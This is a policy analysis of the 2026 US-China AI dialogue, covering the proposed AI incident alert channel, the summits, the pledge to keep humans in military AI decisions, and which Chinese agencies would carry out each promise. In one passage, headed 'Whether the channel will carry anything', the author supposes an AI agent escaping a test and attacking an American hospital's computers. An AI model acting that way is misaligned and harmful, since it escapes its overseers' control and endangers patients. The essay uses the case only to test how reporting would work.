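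About four months later, on 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry later counted the AI discussion there as the first dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent proposed that the two countries set up a system to warn each other of AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)).

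Two days earlier, CNN had reported a near miss, citing anonymous sources. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (王智远, 2026), which retells the story, an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst noticed the error. Neither government has linked this incident to the new channel, so only the timing suggests a connection. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned of a similar risk, that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

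By 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced the dialogue, a next round in November and a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the State Council's version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes, uses "AI" throughout. If officials can't agree on what to call the subject, they will find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

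The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Five days after the meeting, Abiri suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

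| Promise | Who in China would carry it out | Domestic text that repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan of July 2025 | Nobody named; TC260, CAICT, CNCERT, MOST and NSFC by their existing tasks | The Outline, in part: early warning and interpretability |
| WAICO | Foreign Ministry, Shanghai and NDRC | NDRC's cooperation action plan, on aid to developing countries |
| Dialogue with the United States | Commerce Ministry, with technical agencies | Not in the Outline, which the NPC approved two months earlier |
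| Incident channel | Nobody named | The Outline promises emergency response at home, not warnings to foreigners |
| Humans in military decisions | Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces | Not in the Outline's defence chapters |

The NDRC's March 2027 report on the annual plan will be an early chance for the government to turn any of the American promises into a domestic task.

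### Whether the channel will carry anything

If a Chinese company discovered that one of its agents had escaped a test and was attacking an American hospital's computers, it might tell its provincial cyberspace office, which would inform the CAC. CNCERT, MIIT and the public security and state security ministries could each claim the case. Someone would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report and ask the Commerce Ministry, or another body, to contact Washington. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the talks, would have to find the people who protect hospitals, and by then the attack might be over.

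The public record so far supports the expectation that the U.S.-China AI channel will exist without producing results. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 王智远 adds that the two sides disagree over who decides whether a threat is serious. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk frameworks that Washington defined alone.

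The problem exists on the US side too. Graylin doubts that the United States has officials able to carry out a technical arrangement, or a political coalition that could sustain one. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative as seeing "no specific new AI developments" at the September summit. Trump's cabinet has also been divided over chip exports to China.

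China's motives for discussing AI safety are also in doubt. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that Washington should keep the dialogue narrow while applying maximum pressure through export controls. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that China at first showed no interest in the subject, then came to see little downside in discussing it. A government that joins talks for that reason may leave if the downsides grow. But Beijing has put up with some friction. It joined the September talks shortly after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened chip controls again.

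The opposing argument is that a leader's attention can settle bureaucratic conflicts quickly. Beijing accepted the incident channel within six days of Bessent's proposal, with Xi's visit as the deadline. Wen's government stopped the nuclear programme in five days, and the CAC became powerful once Xi took charge of internet policy in 2014. On this view, Chinese government is normally fragmented, but this matters only until a senior leader settles the dispute.

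Both arguments fit the events because they concern different tasks. Leaders can agree on a principle, as they did on nuclear weapons in 2024, without giving any office new work. A warning channel needs a list of reportable events and staff on duty who are allowed to call before every ministry has signed off. A leader's attention helps only if he puts one body in charge, and so far Xi has not publicly done so for AI incidents.

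A narrow agreement would require less from everyone. Graylin's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and rules to avoid collisions while remaining enemies. For AI, the equivalent would be a shared list of incident types, a reporting form and thresholds for when to use it. Chinese experts have asked for similar measures. Xiao, for example, wants technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also planned to share testing methods.

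China has reasons to keep its options open. Asked in September whether the deal with Washington meant a change of position, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they name the two offices that will answer each other's alerts, a ministry in Beijing will have a specific task whose performance can be checked. Another statement that humans must stay in control would not advance the work.
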